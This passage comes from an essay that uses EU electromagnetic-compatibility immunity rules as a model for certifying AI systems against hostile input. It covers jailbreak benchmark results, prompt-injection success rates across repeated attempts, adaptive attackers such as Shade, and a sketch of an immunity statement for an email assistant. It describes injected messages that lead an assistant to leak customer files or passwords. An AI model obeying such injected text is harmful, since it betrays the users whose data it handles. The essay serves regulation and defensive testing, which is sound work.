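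√(6² + 4.5²) = 7.5 dB

Interference occurs when the result falls at least 2.8 standard deviations below that average. If both spreads follow the normal distribution, this happens in about 0.26% of cases. If all disturbances then rise by 6 dB, which doubles their voltage, the share rises to 2.3%, about nine times as many failures. A modest loosening of emission limits can therefore use up much of the margin.

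The calculation depends on strong disturbances meeting weak products only by chance, which is not the case when an attacker deliberately targets a weak product.

This scheme works as intended for mains harmonics. Many electronic power supplies draw current in short pulses, which adds currents at multiples of the mains frequency and distorts the voltage for everyone on the same network. For the fifth harmonic, at 250 hertz in Europe, IEC 61000-2-2 sets the compatibility level on public low-voltage networks at 6% of the mains voltage. IEC 61000-3-2 allows many household appliances to draw up to 1.14 amperes at that frequency. The reference impedance for a household supply is about 1.3 ohms at 250 hertz, so one appliance at the limit adds roughly 1.5 volts, or 0.65% of 230 volts. Nine appliances at the limit, with their harmonic currents exactly in phase, would almost reach the 6% level.

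The corresponding immunity test, in IEC 61000-4-13, applies 9%, which is 1.5 times the compatibility level. All these figures concern the same distortion on the same wires, so a committee cannot sensibly raise the emission limit without reconsidering the compatibility level and the immunity test level.

Compatibility levels also vary with the type of supply. For voltage dips, Academy of EMC describes three classes: protected supplies for sensitive equipment such as laboratory instruments, supplies that match the public network, and more disturbed supplies in factories with welding machines or large motors that start often.

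### A gap of 99.5 decibels

For radio fields the pairing is much looser. A product for the home must withstand 3 V/m. The Class B emission limit, which applies to home computers, is 30 dBµV/m at 10 metres for frequencies up to 230 MHz. On the same scale, the immunity level is

20 × log₁₀(3,000,000 µV/m) ≈ 129.5 dBµV/m

The immunity test applies a field about 95,000 times as strong (99.5 dB higher) as the field a compliant computer is allowed to produce 10 metres away.

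A neighbouring computer in the same room is usually closer than 10 metres. At these frequencies field strength is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so at 1 metre the field is ten times as strong, or 20 dB higher. That is still 79.5 dB below the test level, a factor of about 9,500. If a thousand such computers could all stand 1 metre away, their combined power would raise the field by another 30 dB, leaving it about 300 times too weak to match the test. The gap at 10 metres is similarly large in other cases. Above 230 MHz, where the Class B limit is 37 dBµV/m, it is 92.5 dB. For factories, where the test level is 10 V/m and the Class A limit is 40 dBµV/m, it is exactly 100 dB.

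No committee would ask for 3 V/m to protect products from each other's stray emissions. The figure comes from transmitters, which emit on purpose. A transmitter with a simple dipole antenna produces a field of roughly

E ≈ 7√P ÷ d

volts per metre, where P is its power in watts and d the distance in metres. A two-watt hand-held radio at 1 metre gives 9.9 V/m, and a one-watt radio gives 3 V/m at about 2.3 metres. These results fit the environment classes in IEC 61000-4-3 that Academy of EMC describes. In the "moderate" class, for which the test level is 3 V/m, people use portable radios of less than one watt but not right beside the equipment. In the "severe" class, at 10 V/m, they use radios of two watts or more, no nearer than 1 metre. By the same formula, a computer exactly at the Class B limit radiates like a transmitter of about two billionths of a watt.

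Emission limits protect radio receivers, which must respond to very weak fields. A receiver cannot be immune to noise on the frequency it is tuned to, because it cannot distinguish that noise from the station's signal. Shielding the receiver therefore cannot replace limits on emissions from nearby equipment. A refrigerator's control board doesn't need to detect weak fields, and it can tolerate a field that would drown out any broadcast.

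Radiated immunity levels therefore depend mainly on intentional transmitters, while radiated emission limits depend mainly on radio receivers. The 1989 Directive tied immunity to the disturbance that complying products produce. That approach fits mains disturbances well but radio fields rather badly.

To the extent that an AI agent's hostile inputs come from strangers rather than from other regulated systems, tighter limits on AI outputs will do little to make it more robust. A regulator will then have to set immunity levels from a separate estimate of the hostile inputs in circulation. Such an estimate is feasible for radio transmitters because governments license the powerful ones and standards fix the power of phones.

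Immunity test levels go out of date. The IEC notes that a hand-held transmitter close to a product may exceed the test level, and that the owner may then need special measures. This exception made sense when few people carried transmitters. In 2017 the IEC published a separate test for transmitters at close range, IEC 61000-4-39, but Academy of EMC reports that two years later the general standards for homes and factories did not yet refer to it.

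### Whether immunity needs a law

One view is that the law should restrict emissions and leave immunity to the market, because a product's emissions mainly affect the neighbours, who had no say in buying it, while poor immunity mainly affects the owner, who can complain, return the product or choose another brand next time. Manufacturers do have their own reasons to build products that work. In the European Commission's *Evaluation of Electromagnetic Compatibility Directive 2014/30/EC* (2023), interviewees and experts estimated that manufacturers would have incurred at least 80% of their electromagnetic compatibility costs anyway.

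The United States has largely taken that view. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the country's radio regulator, set its first emission limits for electronic products in 1979. In 1982 Congress gave it the power to set minimum standards for reducing home electronic equipment's susceptibility to radio interference, but the FCC has made little use of that power. Academy of EMC wrote in 2019 that immunity rules were "only a matter of time", and in 2022 that the FCC still specified no immunity level. Manufacturers who want more reliable products and fewer complaints can follow ANSI C63.15, a voluntary guide to immunity testing.

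The American government does demand immunity when it is the customer. The military standard MIL-STD-461 includes a long list of susceptibility tests, which the armed forces write into contracts and can negotiate or waive. Someone buying a refrigerator lacks the engineers and bargaining power to set such terms, and cannot judge immunity in a shop. If the refrigerator later resets itself occasionally, the owner has no easy way to learn why. People consulted for the European Commission's evaluation thought that shoppers chose mainly on price and that non-compliance would not deter them.

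Poor immunity can also harm people other than the owner. If a cheap stereo picks up transmissions from a licensed radio amateur next door, its owner will probably blame the amateur, although the fault is in the stereo. Without a minimum immunity level, such complaints put pressure on lawful operators to reduce their power or stop transmitting. In 1989 the Council stressed another argument, which concerned trade. Without a common EU rule, member states could each write their own.

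The European Commission found that countries outside the EU often have no immunity requirement, and it considers the Directive's coverage of both emissions and immunity an advantage. The evidence for this advantage is mostly opinion. Of 216 respondents to the Commission's survey, 169 saw benefits for immunity, and 102 of those called the benefits strong. More than half of the survey's participants came from industry and another seventh from laboratories, some of which earn money from testing. One expert at a multinational based outside Europe said the immunity rules had met with scepticism at first but had given users and industry certainty.

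A better test would compare how often the same kinds of product malfunction in Europe and in America. The evaluation does not make this comparison, which would be difficult. Manufacturers can generally sell a design that meets the European rules in other markets without changing it, so products sold in America may have the same immunity. The legal requirement also does not guarantee that products in Europe meet it, since authorities seldom test immunity.

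The argument for letting buyers choose the level of immunity is weaker for AI agents than for refrigerators. When a hostile message takes over a company's email assistant, the assistant may send out files about customers or give away passwords to another firm's systems. The company has a reason to buy a more robust assistant only to the extent that it bears the loss itself.

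## Measuring how much hostile input an AI system withstands

An EMC laboratory can state the severity of an immunity test as one number with a unit. A product that passes at 10 volts per metre has withstood a stronger field than one that passes only at 3. Hostile text has no such unit, although European law would benefit from one. Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to have an "appropriate level" of robustness and cybersecurity. This wording is about as vague as the "adequate level" of immunity in the 1989 Directive.

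The article treats accidents and attacks separately. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as resilience to unintended errors and faults, and cybersecurity as resilience to people who deliberately exploit weaknesses. The article also requires the Commission to encourage the development of measurement methods. Researchers already measure resistance by how much an input is changed, how much performance drops under attack, how many attempts an attacker needs, and how consistent the system stays when inputs vary harmlessly.

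### The size of the change

For images, size is easy to define. A digital picture is a long list of brightness values, which engineers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes those values by d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, the size of the whole change is

√(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …)

A norm measures the size of a change to an input, and a norm-bounded attack keeps that size below a chosen limit. Changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a different answer.

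Trying out many small changes cannot rule out a harmful one that the tester missed. Randomised smoothing can, for every change up to a certain size. The engineer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, and has the model classify them all. The most common answer becomes the system's answer. If a share pA of the noisy copies gets that answer and a share pB gets the runner-up, no change smaller than R can alter the result, where

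R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The formula works because changing the picture by a distance R shifts the cloud of noisy copies by R, and the shifted cloud still overlaps the old one. At worst, the shift lowers the leading answer's probability by R/σ standard deviations on this scale and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The two probabilities are equal when 2R/σ = Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB).

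With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. The engineer has to estimate pA by sampling, but this takes little compute. If about 690 noisy copies all get the same answer, pA is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence.

A radius of 1.16 is small. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a change of 1.16 spread evenly over them alters each by 0.003, which is less than one of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The same change concentrated on a single pixel could not turn it from black to white, which takes √3, or 1.73. The guarantee is therefore strict but does not cover a sticker on a road sign. More noise would increase σ, but it would also make the copies harder to classify, which lowers pA.

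The method works much less well for language, because text cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Deleting the word "not" reverses an instruction, while a paraphrase may change nearly every word and keep the meaning. Engineers can measure distances between the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words, but an attacker has no reason to keep those distances small, and may add whole sentences of hidden instructions to an email.

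Certificates of this general kind are still mostly confined to research. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that exact verification, which mathematically proves a property of a network, requires full access to the model and becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. Researchers have verified an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons this way. Levy and Perl prefer statistical estimates, which work on large models without access to their internals, but they acknowledge that industry has not yet adopted the tools they recommend.

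### A compliance certificate in two stages

Levy and Perl want regulators to base a certificate on one of those tools, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment). In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and, after consulting developers, the range of input changes, ε, that the system must tolerate. They regard choosing δ as a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, that developers should not make for themselves. In the second stage, the developer runs the test and shows that the failure rate is no higher than δ. An outside body can repeat the test without seeing inside the model.

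This is close to the division of labour in EMC, where a committee sets the immunity level and the manufacturer tests against it. The range ε corresponds to the test level, and δ is an explicit tolerated failure rate, which EMC immunity standards largely lack.

RoMA makes many randomly changed versions of one input, all within ε of the original. For each version, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be mathematically transformed to do so, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score highest. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of one category, averages the results and adds an error margin.

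On networks small enough for an exact count, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact count took hours. With text, however, the scores often failed the test for normality when researchers simulated typing errors by replacing single characters. The estimates were still good (94.44% against a true 94.61% in one case), but the formal guarantee no longer applied. Levy and Perl suggest redefining ε in such cases, for example by substituting similar words instead of simulating typing errors. A regulator should be wary of that remedy, because users will still make typing errors.

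The proposal is also too optimistic about very low failure rates. Its worked example is an emergency braking system with a δ of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, the figure that aviation uses for catastrophic failures. The error margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of inputs must be at least

n = ln(1/α) ÷ (2t²)

where t is the margin and 1 − α the confidence. Setting aside the conversion from hours to images, a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take some 73,000 years at a million images a second. A margin of 1% needs only about 23,000. The method can therefore support claims about failures per hundred, and perhaps per thousand, but not per billion.

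RoMA makes the same assumption as EMC about the source of disturbance. It estimates how often random changes within ε cause a failure, and Levy and Perl make no claim about attackers. If one change in a million causes a failure, the certificate will show a very low failure rate, but an attacker needs to find only one such change.

### How much worse a system does under attack

Another option is to measure the damage an attack does instead of its size. MLCommons, which publishes the AILuminate benchmark for plain hazardous requests, takes this approach in a companion benchmark for jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, from October. Testers give each system a request as written, then the same request with a known jailbreak applied. The "resilience gap" is the share of acceptable answers to the plain requests minus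 the share under attack.

The testers used 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, and twelve jailbreaks from earlier work. They later dropped one jailbreak because the automatic grader could not handle it. They tested eight models that anyone can download, chosen mainly by number of downloads. Three had at most 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and five were larger. The table gives the share of unacceptable answers for some of the hazards.

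| Hazard | Plain request | Under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| All eleven hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Jailbreaks removed most of the extra caution that the models normally show about violence and weapons. The figures for single hazards are based on few answers, though. A rate of 1.56%, for example, is three of the 192 answers that eight models gave to 24 requests.

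The smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unacceptable answers under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks, failed to understand the altered requests, or replied in a form the grader could not read, but the results do not show which. An earlier version of the benchmark found an overall gap of 19.8 points. The current version's lower overall gap is not evidence that models have improved, because the models, requests, attacks and grader have all changed.

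The grader is the weakest part of the measurement. On a set of answers that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unacceptable ones and flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. At those rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers in the benchmark, yet it flagged only 18.65% of those under attack. The error rates from the labelled set evidently do not carry over to the benchmark, so nobody can use them to correct its results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise and plan a new grader for version 1.1.

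Even with a perfect grader, the gap between a model's rates of unacceptable answers with and without attack would be a poor pass mark. A model that goes from 1% to 10% has a gap of 9 points, while one that goes from 30% to 31% has a gap of only 1, although the second model is worse in both conditions. A regulator would do better to limit the rate under attack, on which MLCommons bases its grade for jailbreak resistance. A model that refuses every request also has no gap. Under EMC's criterion A, a refrigerator that is switched off would fail even though it withstands any radio field, because it does not keep food cold. An AI test needs ordinary tasks alongside the hostile ones for the same reason.

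The benchmark also sends each jailbreak as a single message and does not revise it based on the reply, whereas real users can try again.

### How many attempts it takes

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack attempt has a 0.1% chance of success regardless of earlier attempts, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one breach. The chance is higher if the attacker learns from each refusal. It can be lower if some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an assistant is completely safe in nine situations out of ten, and each attempt in the tenth works 1% of the time. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts in a randomly chosen situation have only about a 10% chance of causing a breach.

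Published results on prompt injection show which way the error goes in practice. Most come from system cards, in which developers describe their tests of a new model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model, and the technology news site VentureBeat does so for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's system card of September 2026.

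| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% at 15 | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% at 15 | 1.5% |

The measured figures are all below the formula's predictions, though for Fable 5.1 the difference could be due to rounding. Some situations evidently resist the attacks almost completely. The formula is a reasonable guide for ten or fifteen attempts but a bad one for a hundred, so a regulator who cares about a hundred attempts has to test that many.

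The figures for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan created with British and American government institutes. It contains 1,804 attacks that people devised in public competitions, across 37 scenarios. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant of the other developers' models, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%. The benchmark's attacks are fixed in advance, and Anthropic calls relying on such collections a common pitfall. It also has Gray Swan run Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice.

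In the coding test, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan ran an earlier version of Shade and then a stronger one that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. In these runs, the models reasoned before answering and had no filter specifically against prompt injection.

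| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker, but less robust than Fable 5.1 against the stronger one. Both tests used the same number of attempts, so that number alone does not define a level of attack, just as a count of static discharges means little without their voltage. An attack budget also has to specify the attacker's skill, knowledge, time and computing power.

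A standard's choice between the two rates also matters. A filter that inspects incoming material for hidden instructions cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell only from 38 to 36. The filter is valuable where defenders can notice and block an attacker after a few failures, but much less so where one success in 200 attempts is enough.

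The test also shows that a certificate should cover the whole system that users get, so a laboratory should test that system rather than a single model. Fable 5.1 has a separate safeguard that sends requests it flags as risky to an older model, Opus 4.8. With the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses, and every successful attack was against it. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

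Anthropic considers Shade's conditions harsher than real life because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test, whereas a real attacker does not know the target's set-up and risks detection with each try. That is a fair argument for an attack on one company, but it is less reassuring for email, where an attacker can send the same message to a thousand inboxes. Anthropic notes that a message that works will compromise every assistant that summarises it. The thousand attempts are therefore far from independent, and they may all fail or mostly succeed together.

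Developers are still difficult to compare because they report different results. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies in spring 2026, only Anthropic reported how attackers' success rate rises with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google published no injection test for its models. OpenAI's later card for GPT-5.6 includes injection results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often through tools and outside content than through direct chat. Such figures date quickly as new models are released. For example, the successor to Fable 5.1 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

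### Ordinary variation

Most disturbances in an EMC immunity test imitate accidents, so the closest equivalent for AI is a test of harmless variation, such as different wordings of the same request, typing errors and repeated requests. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) distinguishes two properties such a test can measure. Sampling stability is how little a model's choices vary when it receives exactly the same prompt again, and perturbation stability is how little they vary when irrelevant details of the prompt change. A refrigerator's control board rarely lacks sampling stability, because it does much the same thing every time.

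Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested both properties in *Humanity's First Exam*, using tasks that most people find easy. One picture shows coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations that change, for instance, the wording, objects or layout.

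On single tries, the best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated runs and related variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). All five could solve every family of variants at least once in four tries, so they lacked consistency. An immunity test also checks for consistency in a product that is known to work.

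These figures overstate how unreliable the models are in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters little to a program that sorts text. But harmless variation can affect safety as well as accuracy. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in syntax made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them, at rates of 5% to 20%.

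A standards committee could use this kind of test to set levels. It could collect real requests for a type of product, measure how much they vary, and choose variations that cover, say, 95% of what users send, much as EMC committees choose a compatibility level. It could set different levels for an office tool and a public chatbot, as the IEC does for homes and factories. Random sampling gives meaningful results here because users who phrase things oddly are not trying to make the system fail. The committee would still have no unit of measurement like the volt and would have to use a fixed collection of variations, some of them secret, like AILuminate's official prompts.

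### An immunity statement for an email assistant

Suppose that a company sells an assistant that reads a user's mail, files it and drafts and sends replies. An immunity statement for it would need several of these measures together. With invented figures, it might read:

- **Product:** version 4.2, with its input filter, its fallback model and its standard permissions.
- **Ordinary variation, criterion A:** the laboratory sets 300 routine tasks, each in four wordings, and runs each wording four times. A task counts as passed only if all sixteen runs are correct. The pass rate is at least 95%, with 95% confidence.
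- **Hostile messages, criterion B:** during an attack the assistant may misfile or delay a message. It must not send, delete or disclose anything without the user's instruction, and it must work normally afterwards.
- **Sudden flood of mail, criterion C:** the assistant may stop until the user restarts it, provided that it loses no mail.
- **Attack budget:** 300 scenarios with 200 attempts at each, by a named attack program that has trained for 100 hours on other scenarios with a stated amount of computing power. It sees the assistant's replies but not its internal workings.
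- **Result under attack:** no breach in any scenario. With 95% confidence, this attacker would succeed in at most 1% of scenarios like these.

The laboratory can claim a 95% pass rate under criterion A only if the assistant fails at most eight of the 300 tasks. If the tasks were as hard for the assistant as the questions in Humanity's First Exam are for GPT-6.2 Astra, the laboratory would expect about 23 failures, and the product would fail. Routine filing should be easier than answering those questions.

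The 1% bound for hostile messages comes from the rule of three, 3 divided by 300 scenarios. The calculation uses scenarios because 200 attempts at the same scenario tend to fail for the same reason and do not count as 200 separate pieces of evidence. Dividing by all 60,000 attempts would understate the bound at 0.005%. Two breached scenarios would raise it to about 2.1%. By the same method, the best result on Anthropic's September card gives a bound of about 2.7%, from a test in which ten attempts at each of 110 browser scenarios all failed against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards. A bound of 0.1% would need 3,000 scenarios without a breach, or 600,000 attempts at 200 per scenario.

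The bound also holds only for attackers no better than the one in the test. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, makes this point about an experiment in which 6,000 injection attempts failed. By the rule of three, those failures would put the success rate of similar, independent attempts below 0.05%, but they don't guarantee any such limit for a more sophisticated attacker. The statement therefore needs a date and the name of the attack program. Because attackers adapt to defences, the seller would also have to repeat the test when a better program appears.

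Willison still advises against deploying a system in which a prompt injection could do irreversible damage. The seller can partly follow that advice by limiting the assistant's permissions. If the mail server does not let the assistant delete anything, no hostile message can make it do so, and that part of criterion B no longer depends on a success rate. Sending is harder to restrict because it is part of what the customer is paying for. The seller could require the user to approve each message to a new address, but the laboratory would then have to test whether users read what they approve.

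## Why an attacker differs from electromagnetic noise

The EMC Directive requires a product to withstand the electromagnetic disturbance expected where people will use it. An electronic till in a corner shop, for example, will be exposed to bursts from the refrigerator and radio fields from customers' phones. The ordinary immunity tests do not imitate a thief who aims a transmitter at the till. EMC engineers have separate standards for deliberate interference and a growing record of experiments on it. Both help show how useful a test designed for accidents can be against people who attack AI systems.

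### Standards for deliberate interference

IEC 61000-2-13, a 2005 standard, defines intentional electromagnetic interference as the malicious generation of electromagnetic energy that disrupts, confuses or damages electronic systems "for terrorist or criminal purposes". The standard covers peak fields from 100 V/m, which is about 33 times the level in the radio-field test for home products and ten times the industrial level. It also covers innocent sources that can produce fields that strong, such as a nearby radar.

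A committee can set ordinary immunity levels by measuring the disturbances in homes and factories, but it cannot measure attacks that nobody has carried out yet. The IEC instead recommended that committees survey the high-power equipment people have built or could soon build, derive standard test signals from it, and amend the signals as technology changes.

IEC 61000-4-36 provides a way to set test levels. *IEMI Immunity Test Methods for Equipment and Systems* (Wraight, Bäckström and colleagues, 2014) describes how the standard sorts attackers into novices, skilled people and specialists. The attackers' equipment ranges from devices that one person can carry to devices that arrive by air. For each group, the standard estimates field strength multiplied by distance, which stays roughly constant as the field spreads out and weakens. In an invented example, a skilled attacker's source has a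 product of 10,000 volts, so the field at a building 50 metres away is 200 V/m. If the walls reduce it by 20 dB, a factor of ten, equipment indoors has to withstand 20 V/m. The contents list of the 2020 edition, in a preview from the German publisher VDE Verlag, includes ready-made radiated test parameters for the skilled group and a procedure for tailoring others.

A power company can use this method to decide how much protection its control room needs, but a refrigerator maker has no reason to, because an attack of this kind is hardly "to be expected" in a kitchen.

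The Directive's emission rules cover one deliberate source of interference, the jammer, a device that drowns out radio reception. A jammer cannot limit its disturbance and still work, so the European Commission concludes that authorities should restrict or prohibit its sale. Wraight and colleagues note that jammers typically need little power because receivers are built to respond to signals of a billionth of a watt or less.

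### Experiments on ordinary products

Early research on deliberate interference focused on powerful sources. It began in the 1960s with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and by the late 1990s had turned to transmitters of several kilowatts. Over the past two decades, security researchers have used much weaker signals, tuned to particular circuits, to make a product register false readings without disabling it.

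*Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) was one of the first systematic studies. It used a transmitter of less than a tenth of a watt to put false sounds into the microphones of consumer devices from up to 1 or 2 metres away. By the dipole formula given above for hand-held radios, a tenth of a watt produces about 2.2 V/m at 1 metre, below the 3 V/m of the home immunity test. The comparison is rough because antennas differ, and it doesn't show that these devices would have passed the European test. But it suggests that a signal can mislead a product without exceeding the test level.

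The same researchers tested a signal of about 10 watts on heart implants. They could stop the implants from pacing and make them deliver shocks from up to 1 or 2 metres away in air. When they put the implants and their leads in salt water, which resembles the human body better than air does, the range fell to less than 5 centimetres.

Other teams have successfully attacked temperature sensors and keyboards. *Trick or Heat?* (2019) reports an experiment in which researchers in the next room shifted an infant incubator's skin-temperature reading by 4.5 °C in one direction and 3.4 °C in the other. The incubator heats or cools according to that reading, and the researchers showed that it could cool to a room temperature of 29 °C without setting off an alarm. *GhostType* reports an effect on 48 of 50 keyboards and keypads from 20 brands.

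Heart implants and incubators are poor evidence against the EMC Directive because, as the European Commission points out, medical devices have their own EU regulation. An ordinary wired keyboard, however, falls within the Directive's scope.

Jiang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed more than 80 studies of such attacks and defences. They found that devices remain vulnerable even though the law requires EMC design and testing for most of them. They argue that EMC is a compromise between cost, size, performance and regulation, which leaves some circuits less protected, and that most of the attacks exploit those circuits. They reject substandard EMC as the explanation.

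The review is also partly reassuring. Most of the attacks worked only at close range in a laboratory, though a few reached beyond 6 metres. Many need a stationary target in a known position. To set a sensor to an exact false value, nearly all the researchers had to watch its output while they adjusted the signal, which a real attacker often cannot do.

### Passing the tests and being safe

Functional safety engineers had reached a similar conclusion about immunity tests without assuming an attacker. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as the circuit that stops a saw when someone opens its guard. Keith Armstrong, a British EMC consultant, has argued since 2004 that immunity tests cannot show that such a system is safe enough, however high the test levels.

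*Why do we need new standards for EMI Functional Safety Risks?* (Armstrong and Pissoort, 2019) describes two cases in which equipment passed tests at up to 100 V/m with the usual test signal. A signal tuned to the equipment's own circuits disrupted it at about 10 mV/m, a ten-thousandth of the field (80 dB lower). By the dipole formula, a one-watt transmitter produces a 10 mV/m field 700 metres away with nothing in between. Testers found both faults by accident, and a test at 200 V/m with the usual signal would probably have missed them too.

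The main argument, though, is that a digital system can have too many states to test them all. A controller with four 8-bit inputs and sixteen switches has 2⁴⁸ combinations of inputs, about 280 trillion. At 100 nanoseconds each, testing them all would take 326 days. A laboratory would have to repeat this at about 230 frequencies to cover 10 to 100 MHz, which would take more than 200 years.

Armstrong and Pissoort estimate that a simple but complete test plan would take 5,000 years, even if engineers could skip nine in ten states and test the rest a hundred times faster. That figure seems to leave out those savings, which would cut it to about five years. But complete testing would still be impractical for their other example, a self-driving car computer with eighteen 8-bit inputs, which has 2⁹⁶ times as many combinations.

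A laboratory can gather evidence about accidental failures without testing every state. If 300 states picked at random all pass, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of states are faulty. This result applies to accidents provided the laboratory picks states in proportion to how often they occur in use.

But safety work requires much smaller bounds. Pissoort and Armstrong, in *Why is the IEEE Developing a Standard on Managing Risks*, derive one from British practice, in which a risk of death above one in a million per person per year calls for a cost-benefit analysis. Engineers generally allot a tenth of the total risk to electromagnetic disturbance, so they need 99.99999% confidence that it will not kill someone in a given year. For the most dangerous occupations, the same method gives 99.99%. Members of standards committees, by contrast, say the immunity standards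 cover 80% to 95% of typical disturbances.

This contrast makes the standards look somewhat worse than they are, because a disturbance they don't cover may not affect the product, and a malfunction may hurt nobody. But these two possibilities together would have to offset a factor of at least 500.

Pissoort and Armstrong propose designing equipment on the assumption that errors will occur. Under IEC 61508, the basic functional-safety standard since 2000, equipment checks itself while it runs. Duplicate channels compare their results, special codes reveal corrupted data, and the system either corrects an error or switches to a safe state. This helps against interference that nobody thought to test for in the laboratory. The engineers' association IEEE (2021) published IEEE 1848, which sets out such techniques for a product's whole life, from specification to disposal. According to IEEE (2025),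 a working group launched in 2023 is writing a version for machinery.

Defenders of the Directive can reply that safety is outside its scope. The European Commission calls it "not a safety related Directive" and points to the laws on machinery, low-voltage equipment and general product safety, which may require more immunity to interference. Interference Technology's *What is Functional Safety?* agrees that the Directive does not cover safety, but adds that compliance reduces safety risks by an unknown and insufficient amount.

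The reply is a good defence of the Directive, but it makes the Directive a weaker model for AI. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company that buys an email assistant with an immunity certificate will probably assume the certificate covers attacks.

### Choosing the worst case

Electromagnetic noise hits a product's weak points only by chance. In the invented example used above to explain the compatibility level, a random disturbance upset a random product about 0.26% of the time. An attacker who can produce the compatibility level of 70 dBµV at will, and can choose among 1,000 products, would find about seven that fail and could then attack only those.

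For EMC, the European Commission makes manufacturers responsible for identifying the worst case among the configurations they foresee in normal use. This rule covers how people arrange and run the equipment, but it doesn't require manufacturers to look for the most damaging signal a clever person could devise.

A laboratory can test all of the roughly 2,000 combinations in a radio-field test, but it cannot test every possible input to a language model. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a 20-token message can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms.

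The laboratory can close part of this gap by using an attack program, such as Gray Swan's Shade, to search for failures instead of picking inputs at random. Finding a failure proves that the weakness exists, but finding none, as with the email assistant above, puts no bound on what a better attacker would find.

### Attackers who read the test

Attackers adjust to what they read, whereas a thermostat makes the same sparks whether or not CISPR has published a new standard. They can use a published collection of attacks to work out which ones a developer has probably dealt with, and they can subscribe to the assistant they plan to attack and practise on it. Foo Kune and colleagues likewise assumed, in their work on hardware, that an attacker may own a device of the same model as the target.

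A defence that does well against the attacks that existed when its developer built it can do badly against later ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

The Shade results in the previous section are broadly consistent with this. The better-trained attacker succeeded in most attempts against Claude Opus 5 but in only about a fifth against Claude Sonnet 5, so a stronger attacker does not succeed equally often against every model.

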